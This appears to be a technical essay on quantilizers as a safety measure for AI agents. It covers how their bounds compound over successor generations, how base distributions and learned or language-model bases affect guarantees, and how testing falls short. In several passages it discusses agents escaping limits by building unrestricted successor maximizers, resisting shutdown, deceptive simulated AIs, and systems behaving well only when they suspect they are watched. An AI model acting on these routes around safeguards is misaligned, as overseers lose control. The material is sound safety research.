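Suppose each of the ten best trades has a probability of 1% under γ, their forecast profits average $50,000, the best of them has a forecast of $55,000, and ε is $100. Under the infrafunction, drawing one of the ten at random scores $50,000 − $1,000 = $49,000, and always making the best trade scores $55,000 − $10,000 = $45,000. An agent that judged itself by U would gain $5,000 by switching from the random draw to the best trade, but by its infrafunction it would lose $4,000. The infrafunction also corrects the choice among the three successors, ranking the one with q = 0.01 first with a score of $40,000.

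Armstrong's earlier *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) describes another class of agents that generally do not turn themselves into maximizers. These agents maximize some function f of their expected utility. If f were highest at an expected utility of 9, for example, a maximizer that made a million paperclips would be a bad successor.

The agent's belief about U also has to last. Diffractor's quantilizer regards U as corrupted in a way that the quantilizer can never repair. If the agent instead believed that U was wrong by at most $100 on every trade, always making the best trade would score $54,900 and the random draw only $49,900. Diffractor proves that this belief leads to plain maximization among the actions that γ allows, and that a range of intermediate cases exists. In one, the agent raises an action's probability in proportion to how far the action's score exceeds a threshold.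 A successor that inherits the random draw but comes to trust U everywhere will therefore drop the draw, with good reason by its own standards.

Even with a fixed belief, an agent's reasoning could change as it observes more of the world. Diffractor proves that an agent can update its infrafunction after each observation so that its original self never expects to do better by having its later self pursue a different infrafunction. The update must account for what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

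For example, suppose an agent has two candidate utility functions and judges each option by its worst score under either. It sees a fair coin toss. On heads, its plan scores 10 by the first function and 0 by the second. On tails, it must choose between x, which scores 4 by both, and y, which scores 0 by the first and 6 by the second. If the coin lands tails and the agent forgets about heads, it prefers x, whose worst score is 4. Before the toss, however, y has the better worst case, because choosing x on tails gives averages of 7 by the first function and 2 by the second, while choosing y gives 5 and 3. An agent that planned to forget about heads would therefore have a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would choose y. Diffractor considers it undesirable for a choice to depend on alternative histories in this way.

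### What the assumption about U leaves unproved

In a comment on the post, alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen argued that keeping the same goal after every observation has little to do with the stability that mild optimizers need. Gillen considers an agent with a safeguard, such as a random draw, against errors in its goal, and calls the agent stable if it almost never follows a plan that gets around the safeguard indirectly, for instance by building an optimizer that does not randomize.

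Gillen argues that an ordinary quantilizer already has this property if U is within ε of true utility on average over γ. A policy that builds an optimizer and so causes great harm that U leaves out must then be rare under γ, because otherwise it alone would push the average error above ε. The quantilizer chooses such a policy at most 1/q times as often as γ does. Gillen extends the argument to a series of actions by drawing each one from the whole-policy quantilizer's distribution, given the actions already taken. Applying the top-q rule separately at each step would not give the same bound, because the 1/q factors would multiply.

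This argument limits only successors that do unrecorded harm, so the agent could still build a maximizer whose results U scores correctly. The quantilizer therefore doesn't meet Yudkowsky's definition, which requires the successor to share the limit. The weaker property may be enough for the designers' purposes, as long as ε is small.

But Gillen mainly objects that the post hides most of the difficulty in its assumption about ε. Simple distributions over policies don't clearly separate the policies that create optimizers from the rest, so policies that create optimizers will always make up most of the probability in some region near the top of the ranking. The assumption then requires U to be accurate about the policies whose results are hardest to foresee.

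A quantilizer is not stable if its base distribution consists entirely of actions by which the agent modifies itself to stop being a quantilizer, because every draw then removes the limit, at any value of q. Another commenter noticed this counterexample after starting to argue that every quantilizer must be stable, since each one acts as if it believed in a small ε. Gillen agreed that it would be wrong to simply assume a small ε in such a case.

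The commenter expected a base distribution of human behaviour to be safer in this respect, because people are not quantilizers and have no such modification to make. But people do build agents. Suppose they build a quantilizer and a plain maximizer with a probability of 0.1% each, and that building the maximizer has the highest U of any action and building the quantilizer the next highest. With q = 0.1, the agent builds each 1% of the time. With q = 0.002, it builds each half the time, and with q = 0.001 it builds the maximizer every time. No value of q makes it more likely to build the quantilizer than the maximizer. Gillen also doubted that anyone could know a base distribution was safe without trying it out many times, which would include its most dangerous behaviour.

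As a workaround, Gillen suggests simple, conservative boundaries around the states and policies that the designers know. When a plan crosses a boundary, the agent lowers the worst utility it considers possible. An agent could learn simple boundaries from few examples, most of them familiar, and a strong optimizer would find it harder to exploit gaps in them. For the trading assistant, one boundary might enclose all states in which only software that the firm has used before can move its money. Suppose crossing it lowers the worst case by $100 million. A plan to build a new trading program with a 1% chance of gaining access to the accounts then loses $1 million in the worst-case score. The loss is the same whether the assistant or the new program would make the final connection.

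A boundary around states thus covers what a successor does, and the agent can calculate this while it works. But the boundary also gives the agent a reason to interfere with people. If the firm's own staff plan to install new trading software, the assistant raises its score by stopping them. Gillen thinks any goal about the course of events has this drawback. A goal defined only over the agent's own policies mostly avoids it, but to show that ε is small for such a goal, the designers would have to work out the consequences of most policies in advance.

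### How the limits combine over generations

Successors can cause more and more harm even if they all keep the limit. Suppose a quantilizer with fraction q₁ chooses a successor, and every available successor is a quantilizer with fraction q₂. Each possible successor s has its own base distribution with expected hidden cost κ_s, so the successor's expected cost is at most κ_s/q₂. The overall guarantee depends on what the designers know about κ_s.

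If κ_s is at most κ for every available successor, then

E_Q[c] ≤ Σ Q(s)·κ/q₂ = κ/q₂.

The first choice adds no further factor to the bound, even if a maximizer makes it, because none of the available successors is bad.

If the designers know only that κ_s averages at most κ over successors drawn from γ, the first agent may pick out the worst of them, and

E_Q[c] ≤ Σ (γ(s)/q₁)·(κ_s/q₂) ≤ κ/(q₁·q₂).

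With a third generation the bound becomes κ/(q₁·q₂·q₃), and so on.

Suppose the trading assistant designs a second agent, the second agent designs a third, and the third trades. When humans make all three choices, one in ten designs for the second agent omits a spending limit. After that omission, one in ten designs for the third agent omits an outside test. After both omissions, one in ten trades is of a risky kind that goes disastrously wrong once in a thousand times. All other paths are harmless, so the chance of disaster is one in a million. If each omission and the risky kind of trade raise the profit forecast, three quantilizers with q = 0.1 make the bad choice each time, and the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The table gives the largest chance of disaster as quantilizers take over more of the choices, starting with the last.

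| Choices that quantilizers make | Base risk at most one in a million for every available trading agent | Base risk of one in a million only on average |
|---|---|---|
| Trade only | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Trade and third agent's design | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All three | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

With q = 0.01 throughout, the last figure would be 100%. At q = 0.1, the average-case bound reaches 100% after six generations.

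The factors multiply because κ describes what a successor's base distribution would do and leaves out the successor's own selectivity. A designer who already knows the expected harm of the actual successors, including the effect of their selectivity, needs only the factor 1/q₁ for the choice among them. In the illustration, people have no record of those successors, so they have to derive the harm from human designs and human trades.

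A reliable check just before the last agent starts work removes all the earlier factors. If the firm runs only trading agents whose base distributions have a risk of at most one in a million, it no longer matters how selectively earlier generations chose among the designs. The check has to be right about every design that can pass, however rare, because earlier generations may have searched for the ones it gets wrong. If agents keep building successors indefinitely, every generation would need the check.

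### Quantilizers that choose their own base distributions

Abram Demski's recursive quantilizers are the most ambitious version of such a chain. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski starts from the idea that nobody can write down a perfect goal or a perfectly safe base distribution, so a system should be able to learn both. Each candidate is a bundle of a goal, a base distribution, a value of q and an answer to the task. Humans supply an initial distribution of bundles. Each round takes the goal from one randomly drawn bundle, the base distribution from another and q from a third, and quantilizes to produce a new bundle. The rounds continue until the distribution of bundles stops changing.

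Demski's revised design, in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), replaces the bundles with question-answering systems that supply the goal and base distribution. By then, Demski had begun to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point, because one round multiplies the risk of catastrophe by at most 1/q, but repeated rounds weaken this bound until there is none.

The total risk might stay negligible if the risk per round falls fast enough. This could happen if each round improves the goals and base distributions for the next, which can then actively avoid catastrophes that the previous round could only hedge against. For example, if the first round has a risk of one in 100,000 and the risk halves each round, the total never exceeds one in 50,000. At a constant one in 100,000, it could reach about 1% after a thousand rounds. Adding the risks this way requires a limit on the risk in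 every situation that a round may start from, since a limit that holds only on average means multiplying again. Demski did not know how to show that the improvement would be large enough.

A commenter on the post proposes stopping unless each new system halves the chance of catastrophe. The previous system would have to estimate that chance, and the commenter warns that one bad estimate in the chain could be catastrophic.

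Random choice can also carry errors from one round to the next in this design. If a round draws a poor goal, it selects a poor system, which supplies a goal or a base distribution to later rounds, and nothing in the procedure corrects the error. The process recovers only if it starts close enough to good values for each round to improve on the last. Demski also suspects that catastrophic systems would be common in any broad base distribution, because for every coherent system with the intended values there are many equally coherent ones with other values. Suppose that one in a billion randomly drawn systems has the intended values and ten in a billion have coherent but catastrophic values. A q small enough to single out the good system is about one in a billion, which makes the bound on the probability of catastrophe 10. Since no probability exceeds 1, this bound gives no protection.

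The same comment suggests sampling only systems that are close to the current one, so that quantilizing has to improve a good system instead of finding one. But closeness is hard to define. A system might give almost all the same answers as its predecessor but recommend a goal for the next generation that favours reversing its values. A measure of closeness would therefore have to compare the answers of the systems' successors, and of their successors, and each generation makes sampling harder.

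Inspecting the current generation may not reveal what went wrong in an earlier one. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski describes how harmful bundles in the initial distribution could select innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs. The harmful bundles would be gone by the time the process settled, so human feedback against them would have no effect, and the successors' bugs would remain in every later generation.

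One reader of *Recursive Quantilizers II* preferred to have each system pass on a much simpler property to its successor. Each system would switch to a safe baseline policy in any situation that was not on an approved list, and people would extend the list over time. If the list were too short, the system would be unable to complete some tasks, and people could notice this and correct the list before building the next system.

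## What the base distribution must be like, and the effect of estimating it wrongly

The base distribution γ is human behaviour in most of the examples above, but the proof of the cost bound doesn't require this. It requires only that γ have a low expected hidden cost and that the agent sample from γ itself, not from an inaccurate estimate of it.

### Low average harm from any source

A base distribution can come from a machine, even one that optimizes. A navigation program picks the fastest route it can find, but if a billion of its routes have done little harm, it may be a better base for a delivery robot than a sample of human drivers. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* says that someone building a quantilizer today would train a policy that seems safe, such as a language model or an imitator of humans, and sample from its better outputs. The bound is useful only if the policy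 is as safe as it seems.

Human behaviour can fail the requirement when its harms are rare and large. Suppose every choice by one group of traders causes $50 of harm to other people. In a second group, one choice in a million causes $10 billion of harm and the rest are harmless. The second group's average is $10,000 a choice, 200 times that of the first. With q = 0.01, the bound is $5,000 for a quantilizer based on the first group and $1 million for one based on the second. Someone who watched a thousand choices by each group would almost certainly see no harm from the second group and so prefer it.

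MIRI reports Taylor's related result that quantilizers behave poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, because the benefits can then offset the harms in the average.

People may also pursue U themselves. The section *When to use quantilization* gives the example of a school that hires at random from the teachers whose students score above some threshold. This works best if the pool contains only a fixed, finite amount of "counterfeit performance", such as scores that teachers raise by drilling students for the test. If every teacher exploits the tests as far as possible, counterfeit performance may be unlimited. A firm that pays its traders by forecast profit has the same problem, because the traders' most harmful habits may score best.

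A base can have a low cost merely because it hardly ever does anything. Let k be the expected hidden cost of γ. Suppose the designers replace γ with a distribution that follows γ with probability λ and otherwise does nothing, at no cost. The expected cost falls from k to λk. But to be as selective as before among the actions that do something, the agent now needs a fraction λq instead of q, and the bound is

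λk/(λq) = k/q.

Adding idle actions to the base distribution therefore gains nothing. A million harmless samples in which a robot twitches on the floor are little evidence that the few motor commands that would make coffee are safe, and a useful quantilizer would choose those commands.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the model it samples from to the extent that it is more powerful. That is too pessimistic when hidden cost is unrelated to U, because selecting for high U then doesn't raise the hidden cost, but designers can rarely be sure that the two are unrelated.

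### A uniform base

A designer with no trusted behaviour to copy might give every option the same probability. How safe this is depends on the options. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, distinguish randomly turning a steering wheel from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Turning the wheel at random soon puts the car in a ditch, whereas reaching a random destination takes skill. An agent skilled enough to bring about any outcome it selects can do great harm.

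In their example, the video game Pac-Man has three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and ends up with either a cherry or an apple. Survival counts as seeking power because it keeps more options open. Giving the endings utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order produces six utility functions. The table illustrates how a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over the endings would behave under each function.

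| q | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version. Suppose the larger set of options contains n copies of the smaller one, each made by swapping the labels of some outcomes. Then, for any utility function, at least n times as many of its rearrangements make the quantilizer favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller. They prove the same for satisficers, and for agents that draw a few options uniformly and take the best, so a milder rule of choice doesn't remove the tendency.

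The last column of the table shows that the tendency comes from the base distribution. Averaged over the six utility functions, the chance of survival is 2/3 at every q, which is the share of endings in which Pac-Man survives. If 999 out of 1,000 outcomes required an AI to stop its operators from switching it off, a uniform base distribution over outcomes would make it resist them 99.9% of the time even at q = 1, where the quantilizer does no selection.

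The result changes if the base γ gives death a probability of 98% and each fruit 1%. With q = 0.1, death is more likely than survival under all six utility functions. With q = 0.01, Pac-Man is again certain to survive under four of them. A base that gives nearly all its probability to accepting shutdown therefore provides some protection, as long as q stays well above the probability of resisting.

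The theorem counts every rearrangement of U equally, although people choose goals for reasons and would never consider most of the rearrangements. In a later forum post of the same name, *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, Turner calls the usual worries about utility maximization subtly misguided, but still thinks the results are informative about the default incentives of agents that choose by outcomes. One reader of the post was unsure what to make of a tendency that holds across rearrangements. The result gives a quantilizer's designers a reason to be wary of one kind of base distribution, but it does not estimate how often an actual agent would seek power.

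### A base that the agent's planner supplies

An agent facing a new problem may have no record of behaviour to sample from, so its designers might let its planner propose the options. Suppose the planner proposes 1,000 plans and the agent draws one of the ten with the highest U. The density ratio relative to the planner's proposals is then at most 100. But if the planner was already searching for plans with a high U, its proposals may have a high hidden cost before the quantilizer selects anything.

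When the planner starts from human behaviour, the two stages of selection multiply. Let π(a) be the probability that the planner proposes action a, and suppose that π(a) ≤ R·γ(a) for every action. Then

Q(a) ≤ π(a)/q ≤ R·γ(a)/q,

and the expected hidden cost is at most R·k/q. For example, suppose the planner works like the analyst's script and proposes the best of 10,000 human trades, so that R can be as high as 10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 may then be 100,000 times as likely as a human to choose a disastrous trade. If the human chance is one in a million, the agent's may be 10%, although its designers would describe it as a mild 0.1-quantilizer. A planner that invents actions no human would take has no finite R.

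The proposals may also be too similar for a random draw to help, if the planner finds one way to exploit an error in U and returns a thousand variations on it. Better planners make this more likely. Turner and Tadepalli expect sufficiently powerful planning algorithms to tend to seek power, like the agents in their theorem, if the algorithms can reliably find high-scoring outcomes.

Unlike this planner, the navigation program has a long record of low cost under fixed conditions. A planner's record on easy problems is weaker evidence about hard ones, where a stronger search may find plans of a kind the planner never proposed before. Designers could reduce the problem by having the planner propose options without access to U, so that its errors are less likely to coincide with the errors in the ranking.

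### How an error in the estimate enters the bound

Even when a safe γ exists, the agent usually works from an estimate of it, γ̂. Suppose the two distributions never differ by more than ε in the probability they give to any event, meaning any set of actions, and that the hidden cost of an action never exceeds C. Let E be the set of all actions that γ̂ overestimates. Then

E_γ̂[c] − E_γ[c] = Σ (γ̂(a) − γ(a))·c(a) ≤ C·(γ̂(E) − γ(E)) ≤ εC.

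The inequality holds because actions outside E can only lower the sum, and each action in E costs at most C. Since the quantilizer samples from γ̂, the ordinary bound applies to the cost under γ̂, and

E_Q[c] ≤ (E_γ[c] + εC)/q.

The agent's selectivity thus multiplies the error as well as the cost. When q is ε or smaller, the right-hand side is at least C, which is already the upper limit on any action's cost, so the bound gives no guarantee. If the harm an action can do is unlimited, no bound holds at any q, because the estimate may include actions that γ rules out.

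The table gives the guaranteed net value of the trading assistant introduced at the start, with an expected human cost of $100 a choice and disasters that cost $100 million, assuming the average forecast profits stay the same.

| q | Exact base | ε = 1 in 1,000,000 | ε = 1 in 100,000 | ε = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | $900 | $800 | −$100 | −$0.1 million |
| 0.1 | $19,000 | $18,000 | $9,000 | −$1.0 million |
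| 0.01 | $40,000 | $30,000 | −$60,000 | −$10.0 million |
| 0.001 | −$20,000 | −$120,000 | −$1.0 million | −$99.9 million |

With an error of one in a million, q = 0.01 is still the best of these settings. Above about 2.3 in a million, q = 0.1 has a better guarantee than q = 0.01, and above 19 in a million none of the four settings has a positive guarantee. An error of one in a thousand is far above that limit but still hard to notice. A judge who sees one action, equally likely to come from γ or γ̂, can identify its source at most 50.05% of the time.

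A different kind of accuracy gives a far better guarantee. Suppose the estimate never makes an action more than ρ times as likely as it really is, so that γ̂(a) ≤ ρ·γ(a) for every a. Then Q(a) ≤ γ̂(a)/q ≤ ρ·γ(a)/q, and

E_Q[c] ≤ ρ·E_γ[c]/q.

This bound requires no limit on C. With ρ = 2 and q = 0.01, the agent's expected cost is at most 200 times the human expected cost, the same bound that an exact base gives at q = 0.005. The condition also allows γ̂ to greatly underestimate the probability of some actions. For example, with ρ = 2, γ̂ can omit actions that make up half the probability under γ and double the probability of the rest. But γ̂ must assign zero probability to actions that are impossible under γ, since any such action would otherwise make ρ infinite.

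### Why ordinary training does not cap the ratio

Developers usually train a model of human behaviour by showing it recorded actions and adjusting it to give them higher probabilities. The quantity that training lowers is the average of −ln γ̂(a) over the records. With unlimited data, this average equals a fixed amount that reflects how unpredictable people are, plus the KL divergence

KL(γ‖γ̂) = Σ γ(a)·ln(γ(a)/γ̂(a)).

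Each term has the weight γ(a), the frequency with which people take action a. Training therefore penalizes a model heavily for giving too little probability to an action that people often take. An action that nobody takes has zero weight, so its probability matters only because it leaves slightly less for other actions.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model copies γ perfectly 99.9% of the time and otherwise takes an action that no human would take:

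γ̂ = 0.999·γ + 0.001·ν,

where ν is some distribution over those inhuman actions. Every human action is 0.999 times as likely under the model as it should be, so the KL divergence is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. If the actions in ν have the highest U, a quantilizer takes one of them 1% of the time at q = 0.1, 10% of the time at q = 0.01, and every time at q = 0.001. The high scores are not far-fetched, because actions outside human experience include ones that exploit errors in U that no person has ever come across.

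The average error is thus tiny even though the density ratio is infinite. The reverse KL divergence, KL(γ̂‖γ), is also infinite here, but developers can't compute it from human records because it requires the true human probability of the actions that the model makes up.

The designers would also be unlikely to notice the extra 0.001 nats. If the model's average loss on fresh human actions is 2.001 nats, it could be this flawed model predicting people whose unpredictability is 2.000 nats, or a perfect model predicting people whose unpredictability is 2.001 nats. Even if the designers knew that the KL divergence was 0.001 nats, Pinsker's inequality, ε ≤ √(KL/2), would only guarantee that ε is at most 2.2%. Guaranteeing an ε of at most one in a million this way would require a KL divergence of at most two trillionths of a nat. Learned models also tend to err most in situations unlike their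 training data, so the error may be small on average over ordinary situations but larger in the situations that matter most.

Another training method targets the ratio itself. A second model is shown actions from both people and γ̂ and bets, at long odds, that a particular action came from γ̂. Developers then train γ̂ so that these bets lose money. At odds of 100 to 1, the second model profits from any kind of action that it can recognize and that γ̂ produces much more than 100 times as often as people do. Like the network that Laidlaw and colleagues use to estimate occupancy ratios, the second model can miss rare events, because an action with a probability of one in a million under γ̂ appears only about once in a million draws.

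The designers can avoid estimating γ by asking people for proposals. N people each independently propose an action for the decision, and the agent picks one at random from the top qN by U. Each proposal is chosen with probability at most 1/(qN), so the expected hidden cost is at most the sum of the N human costs divided by qN. This averages k/q, so the original bound holds exactly, without a model or an error term.

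This protection takes a lot of labour. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 needs at least 100 proposals for every decision. If each proposal takes ten minutes, one trade takes about 17 hours of work, or about 167 hours with q = 0.001. The people who make the proposals should also not compete to have theirs chosen, or they may start to exploit U like the teachers who drill their students. This much work might be acceptable for a few important decisions, but an agent that acts every minute would need a model to generate the proposals.

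### Checking that the base is safe

An exact copy of γ is no help if the designers are wrong about γ's own cost. The obvious test is to draw actions from it and count disasters. If the chance of disaster is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper limit on p after a clean record:

p ≈ ln 20/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without one. A quantilizer makes the test harder, because designers have to show that the base distribution is 1/q times safer than they want the agent to be. The table assumes they want the agent's chance of disaster to be at most one in 10,000 per decision.

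| q | Chance of disaster that the base may have | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million |

A firm with a thousand traders who each make one choice per trading day records 250,000 choices a year. It would need 12 years of records without a disaster to justify q = 0.01, and 120 years for q = 0.001. A single disaster in the record raises the upper limit on the probability of disaster from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

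A base that just meets the standard will usually fail the test. If the true chance is exactly one in a million, the probability of three million clean trials is only 5%. To have a 90% chance of passing, the base would have to be about 28 times safer than the standard requires.

The number of trials needed also grows with the size of the harm. If one disaster costs C, it takes about 3C/k trials without a disaster to show that the expected cost is at most k. With k at $100, that is the same three million trials for a $100 million disaster and 300 billion for a $10 trillion one. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and take place under the conditions in which the agent will work. A thousand traders on one calm morning are not independent trials, because they all face the same market, and their record is closer to one observation of that market than to a thousand.

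Gillen's objection that testing a base means running its dangerous behaviour also applies to trials. It is weaker for a human base, because studying records of choices people have already made adds no new risk, and much stronger for a planner or a new model with no history. If the true chance of disaster is one in 10,000 per draw, a test of three million draws would cause about 300 disasters, unless the designers stopped at the first.

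Designers could instead sample plans from the base distribution and have people read them without carrying them out. That removes the danger of the test, but the readers have to recognize a disastrous plan from its description, and they may miss the hidden costs that the designers failed to foresee when they wrote U. A simulation may leave out the same costs.

For a base that is itself a neural network, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives reasons why a deliberate search for failures is also not enough. In such a search, testers look for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour and train the model until those inputs no longer do. Users may later try inputs that the testers never considered, or search with more resources than the testers had. An intelligent system may also behave well on purpose when it suspects that it is in training, and then even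 three million clean trials would be little evidence of how it behaves in use. When catastrophes are extremely rare, the search can also take more computation than is practical.

Evidence from the structure of the task can replace some of these trials. Suppose a disaster requires three unrelated slips by a trader. About 300 clean trials for each slip would put its chance at 1% or less, and three independent chances of 1% multiply to one in a million. So 900 trials can support a bound that would otherwise take about three million, but only if the slips are independent. If one trader in a thousand is exhausted and makes all three slips together, the true chance of disaster is at least one in a thousand.

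A formal proof could cover every draw, however rare. If the base is an ordinary program, someone might prove that it never places an order above a certain size. But such proofs only rule out harms that somebody can state precisely, and designers who can state a harm precisely could usually add it to U or remove the actions that cause it.

Cohen and Hutter's argument from human motives and abilities also needs no new trials, but it applies mainly to deliberate catastrophes and less to accidents.

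The ground that depends least on foresight is a limit on what any action can do. If the trading assistant's account is small, has no credit and connects only to the exchange, the designers may be able to argue that no single trade can cost other people more than $1 million. The firm would then need 30,000 clean trials instead of three million, which its traders would complete in about six weeks, and an error of ε in the estimate of γ would add a hundredth as much as before. The limit also reduces what the assistant can achieve, and it has to hold against actions that nobody at the firm has thought of.

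## When the base distribution is a learned model

A firm that can't pay people to write a hundred proposals before every trade could instead sample the proposals from a model of people. An obvious candidate is a language model, which has learned from a large amount of human text to predict how a text continues. Adam Jermyn considers this design in the 2022 post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*.

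### Sampling proposals from a language model

The designers write a prompt for the model to continue. Jermyn's example introduces a good person who wants to accomplish some task and is about to describe how. The model generates N continuations, and the agent carries out the one with the highest U. No continuation becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the model, so N replaces 1/q in the cost bound.

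With N = 1, the agent does what a randomly drawn good person would do, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. A larger N makes both more likely, and so does a prompt that asks for an extremely capable person. The model might then play a biologist whose invention does a lot of good but also makes engineered pandemics easier. With enough samples, the selected text may be one that no living biologist could have written, and its simulated author may be a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Jermyn therefore thinks that extra power brings matching risk. Sampling more also adds little power for the computing time it takes. A hundred samples give only 6.6 bits of selectivity, and Jermyn expects that training a bigger model for longer would be a better use of that time.

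A reader replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than agents that don't sample from a generative model, not to make generative models safer. The intended advantage was limited to tasks that need little selection and to training distributions that are safe. The reader expected an unsafe training distribution to matter much more than the trade-off between selection and safety. For example, picking the best of 100 texts raises the chance of disaster at most a hundredfold. If the designers believe one text in a million is disastrous but the true rate is one in a thousand, they underestimate the risk by a factor of a thousand before the agent selects anything.

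Such an error is easy to make with text because people write thrillers, threats and fraud schemes that they never carry out. A novelist's convincing plot to ruin a bank is harmless until an agent acts on it. People's good conduct is therefore weak evidence that an agent acting on a model of their writing would be safe.

### What a prompt costs

Suppose the designers do know that the model's texts have a low hidden cost on average. A prompt already spends part of the guarantee. Let p be the probability that the model would open a text with the prompt unasked. For every text a that opens this way,

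γ(a | prompt) = γ(a)/p, and therefore Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/(p·q).

If the prompt's probability p is 0.0001 and q is 0.01, the ratio can reach one million. A disaster with a probability of one in a million under γ could then happen every time, even though the designers would call their agent a 0.01-quantilizer. Ryan Carey remarked in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that models like GPT-3 can count as quantilizers, but with a q as low as the likelihood that a human would write the prompt, which makes the guarantees very weak. Real prompts are usually far less likely than one in 10,000. If a prompt has 50 words and each has a one-in-20 chance of coming next, p is about 10⁻⁶⁵.

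The harm rises by the full factor 1/p only if all of it comes from texts that begin with the prompt. A request for a muffin recipe probably leads to less harm than the average text. If the designers can measure the harm in continuations of a particular prompt, the bound for that prompt needs only the factor 1/q. But an agent that describes each new situation in its prompt rarely uses the same prompt twice, so its designers have to rely on evidence from other prompts.

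Prompts that ask for rare ability need more care, because they select in the same direction as U. Asking for a plan that only one trader in 10,000 could write, and then keeping the best 1% of the answers, can be as selective as setting q to one in a million.

### How an imitator's errors grow

When a quantilizer's choices lead to a situation that no record covers, the model has to guess what a person would do next.

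Plain imitation has a milder form of this problem. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, trace the standard analysis to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε per action in the situations its demonstrator encounters. Over T steps, it has T chances to make a first mistake, after which it may err at every remaining step, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most T²ε. If ε is one in 10,000, this bound is about 6 wrong steps in 250 and 100 in 1,000. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no method avoids the quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if the learner can question the demonstrator during training.

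Foster and colleagues studied the usual training on recorded actions. They found that the guaranteed error does not depend on T if one of the candidate models matches the demonstrator exactly, the same model applies at every step, and the total reward has a fixed limit. In their tests with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, imitators did no worse on long episodes than on short ones.

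Their analysis compares whole courses of events. Let P be the distribution over courses when the demonstrator acts and P̂ the distribution when the imitator acts. The Hellinger distance D between them is given by

D² = Σ (√P̂(course) − √P(course))².

With M candidate models and n demonstrated courses, D² is at most 2·ln(M/δ)/n with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Grouping the courses into those that end in disaster and those that don't can only reduce D, so

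P̂(disaster) ≤ (√P(disaster) + D)².

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate models, δ = 5%, and demonstrations covering 20 million years of trading. D² is then at most one in a million. If human traders cause a disaster in one year in a million, the imitator does so in at most four years in a million, and a whole-policy quantilizer with q = 0.01 in at most 400. This is a strong guarantee for rare events, but a thousand traders would need 20,000 years to supply the data. Counting every possible setting of a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters as a candidate model makes the required n about a billion times larger. Networks learn from much less data than such counts suggest, but the evidence that they work then comes from experience rather than the theorem.

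Real models also rarely match the demonstrator exactly, for instance because a trader reacts to a phone call that isn't in the model's input. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual training can then produce a model whose D² is about T times that of the best available model. If T = 1,000 and the best model has a D² of one in a million, training might find one with a D² of one in a thousand, which raises the bound on the imitator's chance of disaster from four in a million to about one in a thousand. No training objective that adds up a score for each step can guarantee a factor smaller than order T. Another method can, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

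The problem is worse for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities such as forces, and a copied force is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. The result holds for imitators whose actions vary smoothly with the situation and have either no randomness or the same randomness in every situation. In their simulation of a deliberately hard case, doing nothing kept the system closer to the expert's path in the long run than any learned policy did. Committing to several actions at a time helped, as did a more flexible kind of model. Varied demonstrations can also prevent the problem. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*,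 show that when robots round each action to one of a finite list, the effect of the rounding grows only polynomially with the number of steps, provided the system is stable and the policy is smooth enough.

All these results are about agents designed to imitate the demonstrator, whereas a quantilizer is designed to depart from the demonstrator. Suppose one human year in 10,000 leads to a situation that the records don't cover, and the action the model predicts there is disastrous one time in ten. The imitator then causes a disaster this way once every 100,000 years, which its designers would probably never notice. A whole-policy quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one every 1,000 years. A step-by-step quantilizer may steer into the unfamiliar situation and take the disastrous action every year, if U favours each step on the way.

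### When an optimizer exploits the imitator's doubts

A more careful imitator does not solve this problem and may make it worse. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and Hutter, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, examine an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of its demonstrator. It gives each model a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of program length, then updates the weights as it observes the demonstrator's actions. An optimizer tries to maximize U under a limit on its KL divergence from this imitator.

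Their main theorem says that the limit gives little protection once something happens for the first time, if that event is simple to describe. From then on, some policy gets nearly the highest possible U at a small KL divergence from the imitator, even if the demonstrator would never behave that way. The proof works as follows:

1. Take any model of the demonstrator, and build a twin that makes the same predictions until the new event occurs and then pursues U.
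2. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe U, the event and the target score, plus a fixed amount of planning code.
3. Because the event has never occurred before, the records fit the twin exactly as well as the original.
4. The imitator therefore still gives the twins at least a 2^(−Δ) share of its belief.

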